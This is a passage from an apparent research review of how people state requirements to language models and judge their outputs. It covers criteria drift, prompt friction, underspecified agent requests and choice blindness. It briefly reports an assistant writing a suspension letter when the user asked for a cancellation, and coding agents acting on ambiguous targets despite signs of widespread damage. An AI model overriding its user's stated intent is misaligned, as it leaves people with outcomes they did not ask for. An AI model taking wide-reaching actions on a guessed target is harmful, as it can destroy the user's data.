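But the students recovered their missing objectives from a list of objectives, not from a set of business schools. Bond and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Leon, which found that people described a decision more inclusively when they started from their values than when they started from the available alternatives. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* gives two reasons for omissions. People don't think broadly enough about the range of objectives, as would happen if the manager thought about the database and never about the law. They also don't think deeply enough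 within that range, as would happen if she thought about the law but stopped at the seven-year rule. Reading ten scripts would not obviously fix either problem.

AI can also show people which qualities of an output they could change, instead of giving them finished candidates to react to. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that finds ways a text could vary, such as in warmth or directness, and shows the writer a control for each. The tool relies on people recognising things more easily than they recall them. A writer may not think to ask for a less deferential email until she sees a control for deference.

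### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" based on a study of nine practitioners who had built products or company systems with language models. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to pick out up to three well-known entities from each tweet, such as people or companies, and describe each in one sentence, without extracting hashtags as entities. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic pass-or-fail checks for the model's output with a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria, turns them into checks, asks the user to mark some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that agree with those marks.

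Six of the nine participants began by having the tool generate criteria, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. The other two first graded between five and ten outputs. One of them said that grading had revealed "some rules that aren't included in the prompt". A participant who had not graded first regretted it and said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples.

Shankar and colleagues describe a circular problem in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. Grading first did not solve this, because the people who did so kept refining their criteria as they graded more outputs. The researchers conclude that people cannot fully determine their criteria before judging some outputs.

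For example, the prompt's rule about hashtags left unclear whether the model should list Nike as an entity when a tweet contains "#Nike". One participant thought it should not, while another wanted Nike listed without the symbol. People noticed the question only when they saw outputs that had handled it differently. The tool gave both participants the same check, which looked only for the hashtag symbol, so its results matched one person's grades and not the other's.

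Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was producing. Two of them had at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. An answer listing Nike, Paris and "shoes" would fail the original rule and pass the new one.

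These two people may have realised that their rule was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. It is impossible to tell from the study which happened. The difference matters for oversight because someone who relaxes a rule whenever outputs break it will not notice when a system gets worse.

The evidence that people cannot set criteria before seeing outputs is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. The researchers wrote the prompt, so it is unsurprising that other people found rules missing from it. Participants looked over the table of 100 outputs before they opened the tool, and most then started from criteria that a model had suggested. The study therefore does not show what they would have written after thinking hard about the task without seeing any outputs. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria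 reflected what they wanted, which fits the finding that people recognise many more objectives than they can list.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the criteria settle, because participants were adapting them to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare the process to teaching, where instructors often update a grading rubric as they find common errors. A careful teacher who changes the rubric at the thirtieth essay goes back and regrades the first 29. The manager could do the same if she changed her mind at the sixth script, but rechecking the first five at 20 minutes each would take another hour and forty minutes.

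*ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps programming instructors turn what they learn from reviewing AI-written feedback on students' code into rules. When an instructor rewrites a message, the tool infers a rule for when to make a similar change, and she can correct the rule before applying it to the other messages. In a study of 16 instructors, feedback produced with the tool met 91 percent of the instructors' own criteria, compared with 57 percent when they worked with criteria in ordinary language. This is good evidence that people can show by example what they struggle to state. But the score covered only the instructors' own criteria, so failing to meet a requirement that an instructor never thought of could not lower it.

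### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recorded the criteria people wrote before they saw any output, a record the EvalGen study lacks. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Each person wrote criteria for answers to three requests, such as dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student halfway through an algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes on each request before seeing an answer. They then read three answers, each from a different language model, and spent about 15 minutes refining their criteria or adding new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

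The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian on some of the subjects.

| Subject | Written before seeing answers | Added or refined afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Correct allergens | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Diet safety | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Medical professionals | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Understandable output | 0 | 4.2 |

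The answers seem to have made the dietitians focus less on questioning clients and tailoring advice to them, and more on presentation. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that concrete outputs may have narrowed people's focus. The figures for all subjects add up to 22.4 criteria per dietitian before they saw the answers and 25.6 afterwards, so they had not simply run out of things to say.

However, the right-hand column leaves out criteria that were already on the list and did not change. A dietitian who had written that the answer should ask about a client's dietary history had no reason to write it again, so the fall from 2.6 to 0.6 may mean only that the dietitians had already made the point. There were also only five dietitians, so the averages represent totals of 13 criteria and three, and one or two people could account for much of the change.

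The increases are harder to dismiss. In half an hour of writing, the dietitians produced no criteria about whether a client could understand the answer, but after reading the answers they produced 21 in total. Still, having already written criteria about nutrition, they might have turned to presentation next even without seeing any answers.

Two more groups would help settle this. One would see the answers before writing any criteria, and the other would write a second round of criteria without seeing any answers. If the dietitians who saw answers first wrote far fewer than 2.6 criteria about follow-up questions, the answers would probably be the cause. If those who never saw answers also moved on to criteria about presentation, the order of the work would explain at least part of the shift. The study had neither group, because everyone wrote criteria first and then saw answers.

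Some of the later criteria went beyond presentation. After seeing answers, the dietitians wrote more criteria about diet safety (2.0, up from 1.2), and the mathematics teachers wrote more about interactive questioning (1.6, up from 0.8). Errors in the answers prompted some of the most useful additions. The dietitians had already named some diets that an answer should avoid, and when one answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a ban on both. Another objected to the phrase "likely high" and required answers to call added sugar "high" whenever it exceeded 20 percent of the recommended daily value. These cases support the rival view, because the dietitians already had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to these points until an answer got them wrong.

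Other additions turned a feature of an answer into a requirement. After reading an answer that opened by telling the client a product was a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say "right away" whether a product is ideal. Experts also began asking for bulleted lists and an encouraging tone after reading the answers. The three groups' criteria became more alike as a result. The groups may have agreed on what makes a good answer, or they may have been reacting to the same three texts. Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to "overfitting", in which a machine learning model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

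The language models' later criteria mostly described what the answers already did, and did not address errors or gaps. One model's criterion required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wrote that answers should not use the term. A rubric a model writes after reading a set of answers may therefore reward whatever those answers have in common, including their omissions. However, the researchers gave the models only simple instructions, and the models date from 2024.

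Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before they see any outputs, then come back to look for errors and missing content. This resembles the second careful pass that Berry and Wing thought produced good software. But nobody tested whether criteria from either stage, or both, led to better judgments.

### Changes of standard and ordinary inconsistency

People also change their judgments when they have learned nothing new. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one that the experimenters had taken from a recent paper in the participant's field. The idea from the paper was the same in both rounds, but participants did not know it would be repeated. It served as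 a control, because any change in its score had to come from the rater or the circumstances.

The control idea's score rose by an average of 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is small enough to be due to chance. Individual scores changed much more, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person's view of the idea had changed. These results are better evidence of inconsistency than of movement in one direction, despite the word "drift" in the title. Inconsistency may also explain some of the changed grades in the EvalGen study.

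The researchers also used the first round of scores to tune the AI system that selected ideas for the second. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the unchanged control idea's score had risen by 0.44, so the researchers concluded that the improvement disappeared once they allowed for drift. That correction depends on one control idea per person, and the rise in its score may be due to chance. The corrected estimate is a loss of 0.16 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45, so the tuning may have helped.

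Participants did not detectably change how much importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity between rounds. This does not count against criteria drift, because the survey listed the same eight qualities both times, so participants could not add or drop criteria as people did in the other two studies.

Judgment can also be unsteady when people work from a fixed list of criteria. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports on evaluators who scored AI answers over three rounds. They merged the criteria they had been given into a few overall impressions and tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. A principal can write excellent requirements and still judge by general impression if she does not check the output against each requirement separately.

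### Criteria that fit a favourite

None of these studies compared people who committed to criteria in advance with people who did not, but research on hiring has. *Constructed Criteria* describes three experiments in which participants assigned male and female applicants to jobs stereotypically associated with one gender. Participants redefined the job to require whatever credentials the applicant of the preferred gender happened to have, rather than seeing the men and women as having different strengths. When participants committed to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

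The manager has no such prejudice about scripts, but she may come to prefer the shortest one, or the first that runs without an error. If it lacks a dry run, she might decide that a dry run was never essential. If she had written a list beforehand, she could still change her mind, but she could at least see that she was doing so. The hiring experiments can't show how often people favour one AI output strongly enough for this to happen.

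### Visible violations and invisible omissions

A principal usually learns about her requirements from an output only if she can see the failure in the output itself. Suppose the manager's specification doesn't cover customers' names. She runs a script on test data, opens the log and reads "Deleted: Maria Jensen, account 40718". She sees at once that the script has erased a customer's record but kept the customer's name in the log, and she discovers a requirement she had not thought of. The dietitian who read a recommendation for carb cycling learned in the same way, as did Boehm's prototyping teams when they tried out their own menus.

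Suppose the manager has corrected this and the next log reads "Deleted: account 40719". The account belongs to someone who is suing the firm, so the script should have kept the record. Nothing looks wrong in this line, or would in a thousand more like it. The manager can find the error only by comparing the log with the legal department's list of holds, and she won't do that unless she remembers that holds exist.

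People tend to give missing information too little weight, even when they can see part of it. According to *Incomplete Information Consumer Choice*, buyers give more weight to attributes described for every option than to attributes described for only some. They also interpret the gaps in favour of the option that is ahead on the shared attributes. Buyers who considered the importance of each attribute before choosing were less susceptible.

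Generating more scripts could help by producing one that does check for legal holds. If each script had an independent 5 percent chance of including such a check, there would be a 40 percent chance of getting at least one that did among ten scripts, and a 99 percent chance among a hundred. These figures are a best case, because scripts from one model are not independent. The manager would also have to notice a few unusual lines in one script out of a hundred and work out why they are there.

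Sometimes people learn what an output left out only when they use it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their own chatbot conversations over two weeks, then rate 71 of those conversations again about 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 of the 71 second ratings and rose in eight. The overall fall was barely significant at the 5 percent level, and changes in the other four qualities analysed were not significant. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues. One of them replied that the policy had been repealed, which the participant could not have discovered by rereading the answer.

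People can notice an omission before seeing its consequences if they have something to compare the output with. In Tang and colleagues' preliminary study, ten people with teaching experience reviewed AI-written feedback next to the student's program. One reviewer rewrote messages that failed to point out the student's key mistake, which only someone who had read the program could notice. Yet in 54 of 178 cases, reviewers handled a message without interacting with the program, although they may have read it on the screen. The manager could similarly compare the legal department's list with the script's dry run.

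## Whether people write less when a language model answers at once, 2025 and 2026

The dietitians and teachers who listed criteria before seeing any answers did so because researchers asked them to. In ordinary use, people decide for themselves how much to write, and they may write less because another answer takes only seconds. Two experiments from 2026 come closest to testing this with language models. Making people wait longer for each answer had no detectable effect on how often they prompted, but making them hold a button or pump a slider to submit a short prompt led them to write more. Neither experiment measured whether people stated more of their requirements, though other studies show what people usually leave out and what harm the omissions do.

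### Waiting for the first word

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for each answer to start. The text then appeared at the same speed for everyone. About half the participants did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan for a collaboration platform. The others did three advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who wanted to become a full-time artist. The 2-second wait is close to normal. In tests with two newer models, *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports median waits of 0.55 to 2.04 seconds before the first text appeared on screen.

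People sent an average of 6.2 prompts over the three creation tasks and 5.1 over the three advice tasks. The length of the wait made no significant difference. But with only about 80 people for each wait length, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one prompt per person.

Few people asked for another version of an answer, however quickly the model responded. Only 16 of the 240 regenerated one, and 13 edited an earlier prompt. People so rarely generated several answers and chose among them that the experiment can't show whether a delay discourages this.

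The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how well people specify what they want. The insurance manager might send six prompts about her deletion script whether each answer takes 2 seconds or 20, but mention legal holds in the first one only when the wait is longer. Tan and colleagues' system recorded the text of every prompt, so it should be possible to count the requirements in each one, but their results compare only how often people took actions such as prompting, copying and pasting.

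Even the longest wait added 18 seconds to each of about six prompts, or less than two minutes to a session that typically lasted 25. In the earlier model of how long to spend specifying, a manager who needs five minutes to check each script should spend only about 3 percent longer specifying if the wait grows from 2 seconds to 20. Delays of two or three seconds changed behaviour in the puzzle experiments, but some of those players waited that long on dozens of moves per puzzle.

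One hundred and forty participants noticed a delay and described its influence. Sixty-three said it made little or no difference, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. About 9 percent said they had changed how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt, sending fewer prompts or double-checking the answers. Only five, all of whom had the 9-second wait, described using the time productively, such as by rereading the instructions or planning the next prompt.

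The wait had a clearer effect on how people judged the answers. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for the 9-second wait and 6.11 for the 20-second wait, although the same model wrote them all. People seem to have judged fast answers slightly more harshly, but the ratings don't show that anyone checked the answers more closely. The ratings do suggest a risk in using delay as friction, because users may think an answer is better just because they waited longer for it.

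### Paying to submit a short prompt

In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, Joshi and Vogel (2026) asked 29 people to write prompts for short stories about three given nouns. Each person used three interfaces. One had an ordinary submit button, and the other two had a gauge that filled as the person typed and was full at 150 words. Anyone who wrote less had to fill the rest by holding down the button for up to 60 seconds in one interface, or by moving a slider up and down as many as 225 times in the other. A 15-word prompt required 54 seconds of holding or 203 slider movements.

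In a follow-up, 30 new participants used the same interfaces, but a language model also offered suggestions whenever they stopped typing. The suggestions were questions, such as how the characters' relationship influences the story.

| Median prompt length (words) | Ordinary button | Holding the button | Pumping the slider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without suggestions | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| With suggestions | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |

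Everyone used the ordinary button first, because Joshi and Vogel worried that people would write more with it after using the others. Practice or growing interest in the task could therefore explain part of the increase. People's responses to having to hold the button are better evidence. When they first tried to submit a prompt this way, they had written a median of 20 words. Twelve of the 29 then added a median of 42.5 words, although they had presumably thought they were finished. But 16 added nothing, and 15 of them accepted the hold because they had written fewer than 150 words.

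Writing more did not save people time. Each extra word shortened the time they had to hold the button by 0.4 seconds, but a word takes 1.5 seconds to type at 40 words a minute. Some people may have written more because they disliked holding the button or took the gauge as an instruction to write 150 words. Others may have found they had more to say, and seven participants mentioned having time to reflect or feeling encouraged to add detail.

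Joshi and Vogel's gauge penalised prompts of under 150 words. This differs from the expense that generative AI has reduced, which applied to every attempt, however long the prompt. The results therefore show that a designer can get people to write longer prompts, but not that cheap generation makes prompts shorter.

A longer prompt isn't necessarily a better specification, either. The stories did resemble the longer prompts more closely, so the extra words had some influence. But the manager can't invent details as a story writer can, because she has to know what her firm's policy requires. *From Prompts to Propositions* (2025), an analysis of students' prompts, compared 41 successful prompts with shorter versions that also worked. In 35 cases the shorter prompt contained the same constraints, which suggests that most of the students had only tightened the wording. One student submitted 38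 prompts in a row, most of them unchanged.

The suggestions are more promising than the gauge because a question can bring up something the writer had not considered. The manager might well remember legal holds if asked whether there are any records the script must never delete. Twenty-four of the 30 participants appreciated the suggestions, but alone they did not significantly lengthen prompts. People who could submit whenever they liked saw a median of 4.5 suggestions, compared with 22 or 23 for the other two interfaces. The limit on submitting may have kept people at the prompt long enough for the questions to help. Even so, the median lengths of 155 and 150.5 words suggest that many people wrote just enough to fill the gauge.

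### What people ordinarily ask for

On simple tasks, people often take the first answer. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a one-sentence review of a water bottle. More than 81 percent of the conversations with the AI system consisted of a single prompt and its answer, and people copied 41 percent of the prompts directly from the instructions.

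Neither habit was careless here, because the instructions were already a complete specification and the researchers rejected only about 2 percent of the AI-assisted answers as wrong or poor. Pasting also cut the average time per task from 102 seconds to 66. The manager might likewise do well to paste in the whole retention policy instead of summarising it from memory. Participants in the study by Tan and colleagues could not copy the task text, so they had to put the task into their own words.

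Yu and colleagues also found that people underestimate how long it takes to work with AI. Participants expected tasks to take 43 seconds on average, but they took 86, with 49 spent on prompting and 38 on reading and using the answer. People who make this mistake will probably also underestimate the value of a good specification. In the earlier model, a manager who expects each attempt to take half its actual time will spend about 30 percent too little time on the specification.

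For work with more at stake, *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 opening requests that software developers had sent to coding agents, AI systems that can edit and run code on their own. In 88 percent, the developer named the problem or the wanted feature and added little or nothing else. Only 5 percent included what the program should do instead or why the developer wanted the feature. In a typical request, a developer might report that a program crashes on empty input and ask for a fix, without saying whether the program should return an empty result, show an error or ask for the input again.

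Kim and colleagues compared these requests with the tasks in two widely used tests of coding agents, which come from problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub. Only 7 percent of those reports were that sparse. The difference is consistent with people writing less when an attempt takes little effort, since GitHub reports go to human maintainers, whose attempts take more. It could also have other causes. The test makers selected the reports, and GitHub offers templates that prompt users for particular details. Developers may also write less to an agent because it can read the project's code, or because they expect to add more later. Kim and colleagues kept only the first request from each session, so their figures leave out any later additions.

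### What the omissions cost

To measure the effect of sparse requests, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 of the test tasks in the style of the real requests and gave both versions to seven models. The share of tasks solved was an average of 6.4 percentage points lower for the sparse versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, solved 53.9 percent of the originals and 45.9 percent of the rewrites. The models evidently inferred much of the missing information from the code.

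For bug fixes, stating the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about 8 points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. A developer may therefore gain more from adding a sentence about what the program should do than from adding a page of technical background.

Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included only some of the requirements. In 41.1 percent of cases where a requirement was left out, the models still met it at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, but 22.9 percent for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather. A requirement about legal holds is also of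 this kind, since most customer records are not under one.

Behaviour that a prompt doesn't ask for can also disappear when the developer updates the model. Across updates of GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, the success rate fell by more than 20 percent for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. After an update between May and August 2024, GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it.

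The models met each requirement less reliably when the prompt stated many of them. They met a requirement 98.7 percent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the figure fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Yang and colleagues improved results by automatically searching for a subset of requirements to state, which also shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. Newer models may handle long lists better, but a short prompt does not necessarily mean that its writer gave it little thought.

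Yang and colleagues also recommend testing a model's output against all the known requirements, including those left out of the prompt. The manager could do this by checking the output against all six of her requirements, even if she finds from experience that the prompt needs to include only three.

Some studies from 2026 find much larger losses from missing information. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) reports that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in mathematics, medical questions and coding. Models often failed to detect that anything was missing. The loss presumably depends on what was removed, since a maths problem without one of its numbers may have no answer.

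*AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents, separates three kinds of missing or ambiguous information. When goals were unclear, the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear background information made agents use about 66,600 more tokens per task without improving their success. Unclear constraints made agents more likely to break them. Of these failures, a broken constraint would be the easiest for the person who assigned the task to miss.

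*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 groups of tasks in running and maintaining software, each drawn from real incidents. The safe action stayed the same while the clarity of the instructions varied. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target ambiguous, and signs that an action could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on what they did. This is worrying for someone who asks an agent to delete "old customer records", because the agent could delete the wrong ones despite such signs.

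Less detail can occasionally help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) tested ten models and found that removing detail from harder programming problems had almost no net effect. In some cases, a word, variable name or constraint in the original problem had led the model to a wrong solution, and removing or softening it produced a correct one. Removing a misleading variable name is different from forgetting a requirement that the finished program must meet.

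### Requirements given one at a time

The rival view expects specifications to improve because people who write little at first can add requirements as they see what is wrong. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested how well models handle instructions that arrive gradually. The study split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces and compared giving a model the whole instruction with revealing one piece per message.

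One instruction asked how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has received the 20 and the 60 but not the melting rate may answer three hours, and must then abandon that answer when the last piece arrives.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 percent when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. GPT-4.1 wrote correct database queries 93 percent of the time when it received the instructions whole and 46 percent of the time when it received them in pieces. Models kept about 95 percent of their original scores when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so splitting the text was not itself the problem. In a smaller test with two models, scores fell even when the instructions came in only two pieces.

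Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and found that the best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on those answers after new information had contradicted them. Because results vary so much between runs, accepting the first answer is risky.

Restating the requirements helped more in a new conversation than at the end of the old one. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received the instructions whole and 59.1 when it received them in pieces. A final message that repeated every piece raised the score to 76.6, recovering about half of the loss. Giving the same list at the start of a new conversation raised it to 90.9. A manager who has discovered her requirements by looking at scripts should therefore collect them in one list and start a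 new conversation, much as Berry and Wing's second pass would suggest. Only about 11 percent of Tan and colleagues' participants started a new conversation, although each had three separate tasks.

In Laban and Hayashi's conversations, a small language model played the user. It supplied the next piece of information without objecting when an answer was wrong. A real person might correct the mistake, but might also leave out some of the information. The experiment tested how the models handled delayed information and did not measure how often people delay it.

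Newer models still lose accuracy in this test, though some lose less. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for the older GPT-4o and 0.224, the largest, for the small model Qwen3-14B. The comparison left out some of the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so it may overstate the problem for people who use those.

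Li and colleagues also replaced each of the model's earlier answers with the single word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Scores rose a lot on tasks that involved calling other software but fell on programming tasks, where earlier code may have been worth keeping. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found a similar partial recovery on maths problems after removing earlier answers.

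Training may solve more of the problem. According to *Found in Conversation* (2026), small models trained to handle instructions in pieces reached 92 to 100 percent of their original scores on complete instructions. If larger models improve as much, postponing a requirement could reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Letting the model ask

An AI system can also ask for missing requirements before it starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Clar* with 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client with no set limit, and then built the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5 percent on questions about what the client wanted, and 67 of its 100 programs passed all the tests. Across the nine models, those that scored higher on these questions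 also tended to build more programs that passed.

The agents had explicit instructions to ask about important details, and the simulated client could consult a complete list of requirements. The manager has no such list, so she would depend on the agent to ask about records the firm has to keep.

In the original Upwork conversations where real clients mentioned requirements they had left out of their initial request, an average of 69 percent of those requirements came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. This is a rough measure of timing, and the timestamps don't show whether clients thought of the rest only after seeing part of the software.

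## Choosing among candidates: how closely people look, 2025 and 2026

Somebody still has to judge what an agent produces, however well it questions its client. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, people accepted many faulty AI suggestions and often failed to object when a researcher swapped the answer they had chosen for the one they had rejected. People rejected more of the faulty suggestions when they had to write down their reasons. There is much less evidence on the second link, the claim that people check each candidate less closely when candidates are easy to get.

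### Choices that people did not recognise

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people keep track of their own preferences when they label AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better answer in each, as annotators do in reinforcement learning from human feedback. After half of these choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

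The 50 participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 percent went unreported, and 39 participants reported none. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". They first found it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87 percent of swaps as they happened.

One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus over one that said Lucifer was itself a planet. When the page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

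Reactions like this were in the minority. In 21 percent of the swaps, the reason people gave fitted only the displayed answer. In 34.5 percent, it fitted the answer they had originally chosen, as when someone praised details about Columbus that the displayed answer did not contain. In another 35.5 percent, the reason was too vague to match to either answer, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 9 percent, people reported the swap.

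Someone who prefers an answer because it meets a definite requirement that the other one fails should easily notice the swap. The people who defended the answer they had rejected were apparently taking their reasons from the text in front of them. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' suggestion that annotators often form a preference on the spot. But some people may have had a good reason when they chose and then forgotten it, since they were reading 20 pairs of unfamiliar texts. In other cases the two answers may have been about equally good. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

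People seem to notice more when they hold a view beforehand. In an earlier experiment that Wu cites, researchers reversed people's stated moral attitudes, and participants detected between a third and a half of the changes. A written specification might help in a similar way. If the insurance manager picks the fourth script and someone installs the seventh by mistake, she can check the seventh against her list of six requirements without remembering why she liked the fourth.

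### Noticing without saying so

Some participants, who were doing paid work online, may have noticed a swap but not reported it because they took it for a technical fault or worried that complaining would delay payment. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written reason explicitly mentioned it, so a complaint about the quality of the displayed answer did not count. Eleven people reported at least one swap as it happened, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire at the end. Those nine may have noticed at the time, or the questionnaire may have made them suspicious afterwards. Wu also cites a 2025 study of pupil size suggesting that some people register a change without reporting it.

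The reasons that fitted the original choice are harder to interpret. They could come from people who noticed the swap and politely answered the question they thought the researcher had meant to ask, or from people who remembered what they had liked and barely looked at the page. Wu argues that this makes no difference in training, because an annotator who stays silent leaves the same record either way. It does matter for interface design, because a button for reporting mistakes would help only the people who notice them.

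The experiment produced no wrong labels, because the swap came after people had chosen. To study the effect of wrong labels, Wu separately trained reward models on data with a known share of the labels reversed. With 10 percent reversed, a model's accuracy at predicting preferences fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer could easily overlook the problem. The human experiment did not measure how many labels are wrong in practice. Real annotation platforms often keep both answers on screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

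In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), participants told an AI assistant to write a cancellation letter, but in one condition it wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead. Of the 60 people in this condition, 45 sent the letter. Eleven of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel, so they had accepted a candidate that failed their main requirement. The other 34 gave suspension as their aim. They may have found the assistant's version more sensible, or adjusted their aim to match what they had sent, which would be an extreme form of criteria drift. When the assistant openly resisted the instruction, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked.

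### Giving reasons before accepting

Wu's participants explained their choices after making them. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, made the explanation part of the decision. Students on a data science course at a US university had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to each draft. The researchers had designed four of the eight to be bad advice:

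- a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
- an illogical interpretation of the possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal

All the students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. The main comparison involved 129 of them. Half accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and the other half also had to write a brief reason each time.

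| | Decision only | Decision and reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |
| Median decision time, students who accepted all eight (seconds) | 53 | 123 |
| Median decision time, other students (seconds) | 121 | 297 |

Writing reasons reduced the average number of flawed suggestions a student accepted from 2.6 to 1.6 out of four. It did not make students reject sound suggestions more often, so general suspicion does not explain the drop. Fewer students accepted all eight suggestions, but this result was less certain, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7 percent of the time.

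Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. A third group could accept all the suggestions with one click, and 32 percent did so, almost the same share as among students who had to click on each one. Tao and colleagues conclude that students became more critical because they had to state their reasoning, and that extra clicks would not have had this effect. But the students who wrote reasons also spent more than twice as long on their decisions, which could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require another group that spent the same time writing something unrelated to the quality of the suggestions.

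Many students gave shallow reasons for their decisions. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, the most common explanation was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others cited a general rule, such as that extra evidence is always good, or repeated the benefits stated in the suggestion. Some students rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary".

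Students who correctly rejected the made-up theory often didn't notice what was wrong with it. Only 14 of the 64 students who gave reasons questioned whether the theory or its references were accurate. Eighteen rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it, so they might have accepted a made-up theory that supported their argument. Twenty-two students spotted the logical mistake in the suggestion about results. They could find that mistake by thinking about the sentence itself, whereas anyone unfamiliar with the theory had to look it up.

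The insurance manager would have the same problem if she had to justify accepting a script. She could write "deletes old records and keeps a log" without thinking of legal holds. A more specific question, such as how the script handles each requirement in the retention policy, would be harder to answer without checking the script. Tao and colleagues similarly recommend telling students what to evaluate and what evidence to look for.

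The exercise was ungraded, and half of the suggestions were deliberately flawed, so the acceptance rates don't show how often students accept bad advice in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't measure whether the revised proposals were better. Still, this is the clearest evidence here that adding friction when people accept suggestions can make them less likely to accept flawed ones. Joshi and Vogel's button and slider added friction before generation, which lengthened prompts but didn't necessarily improve them.

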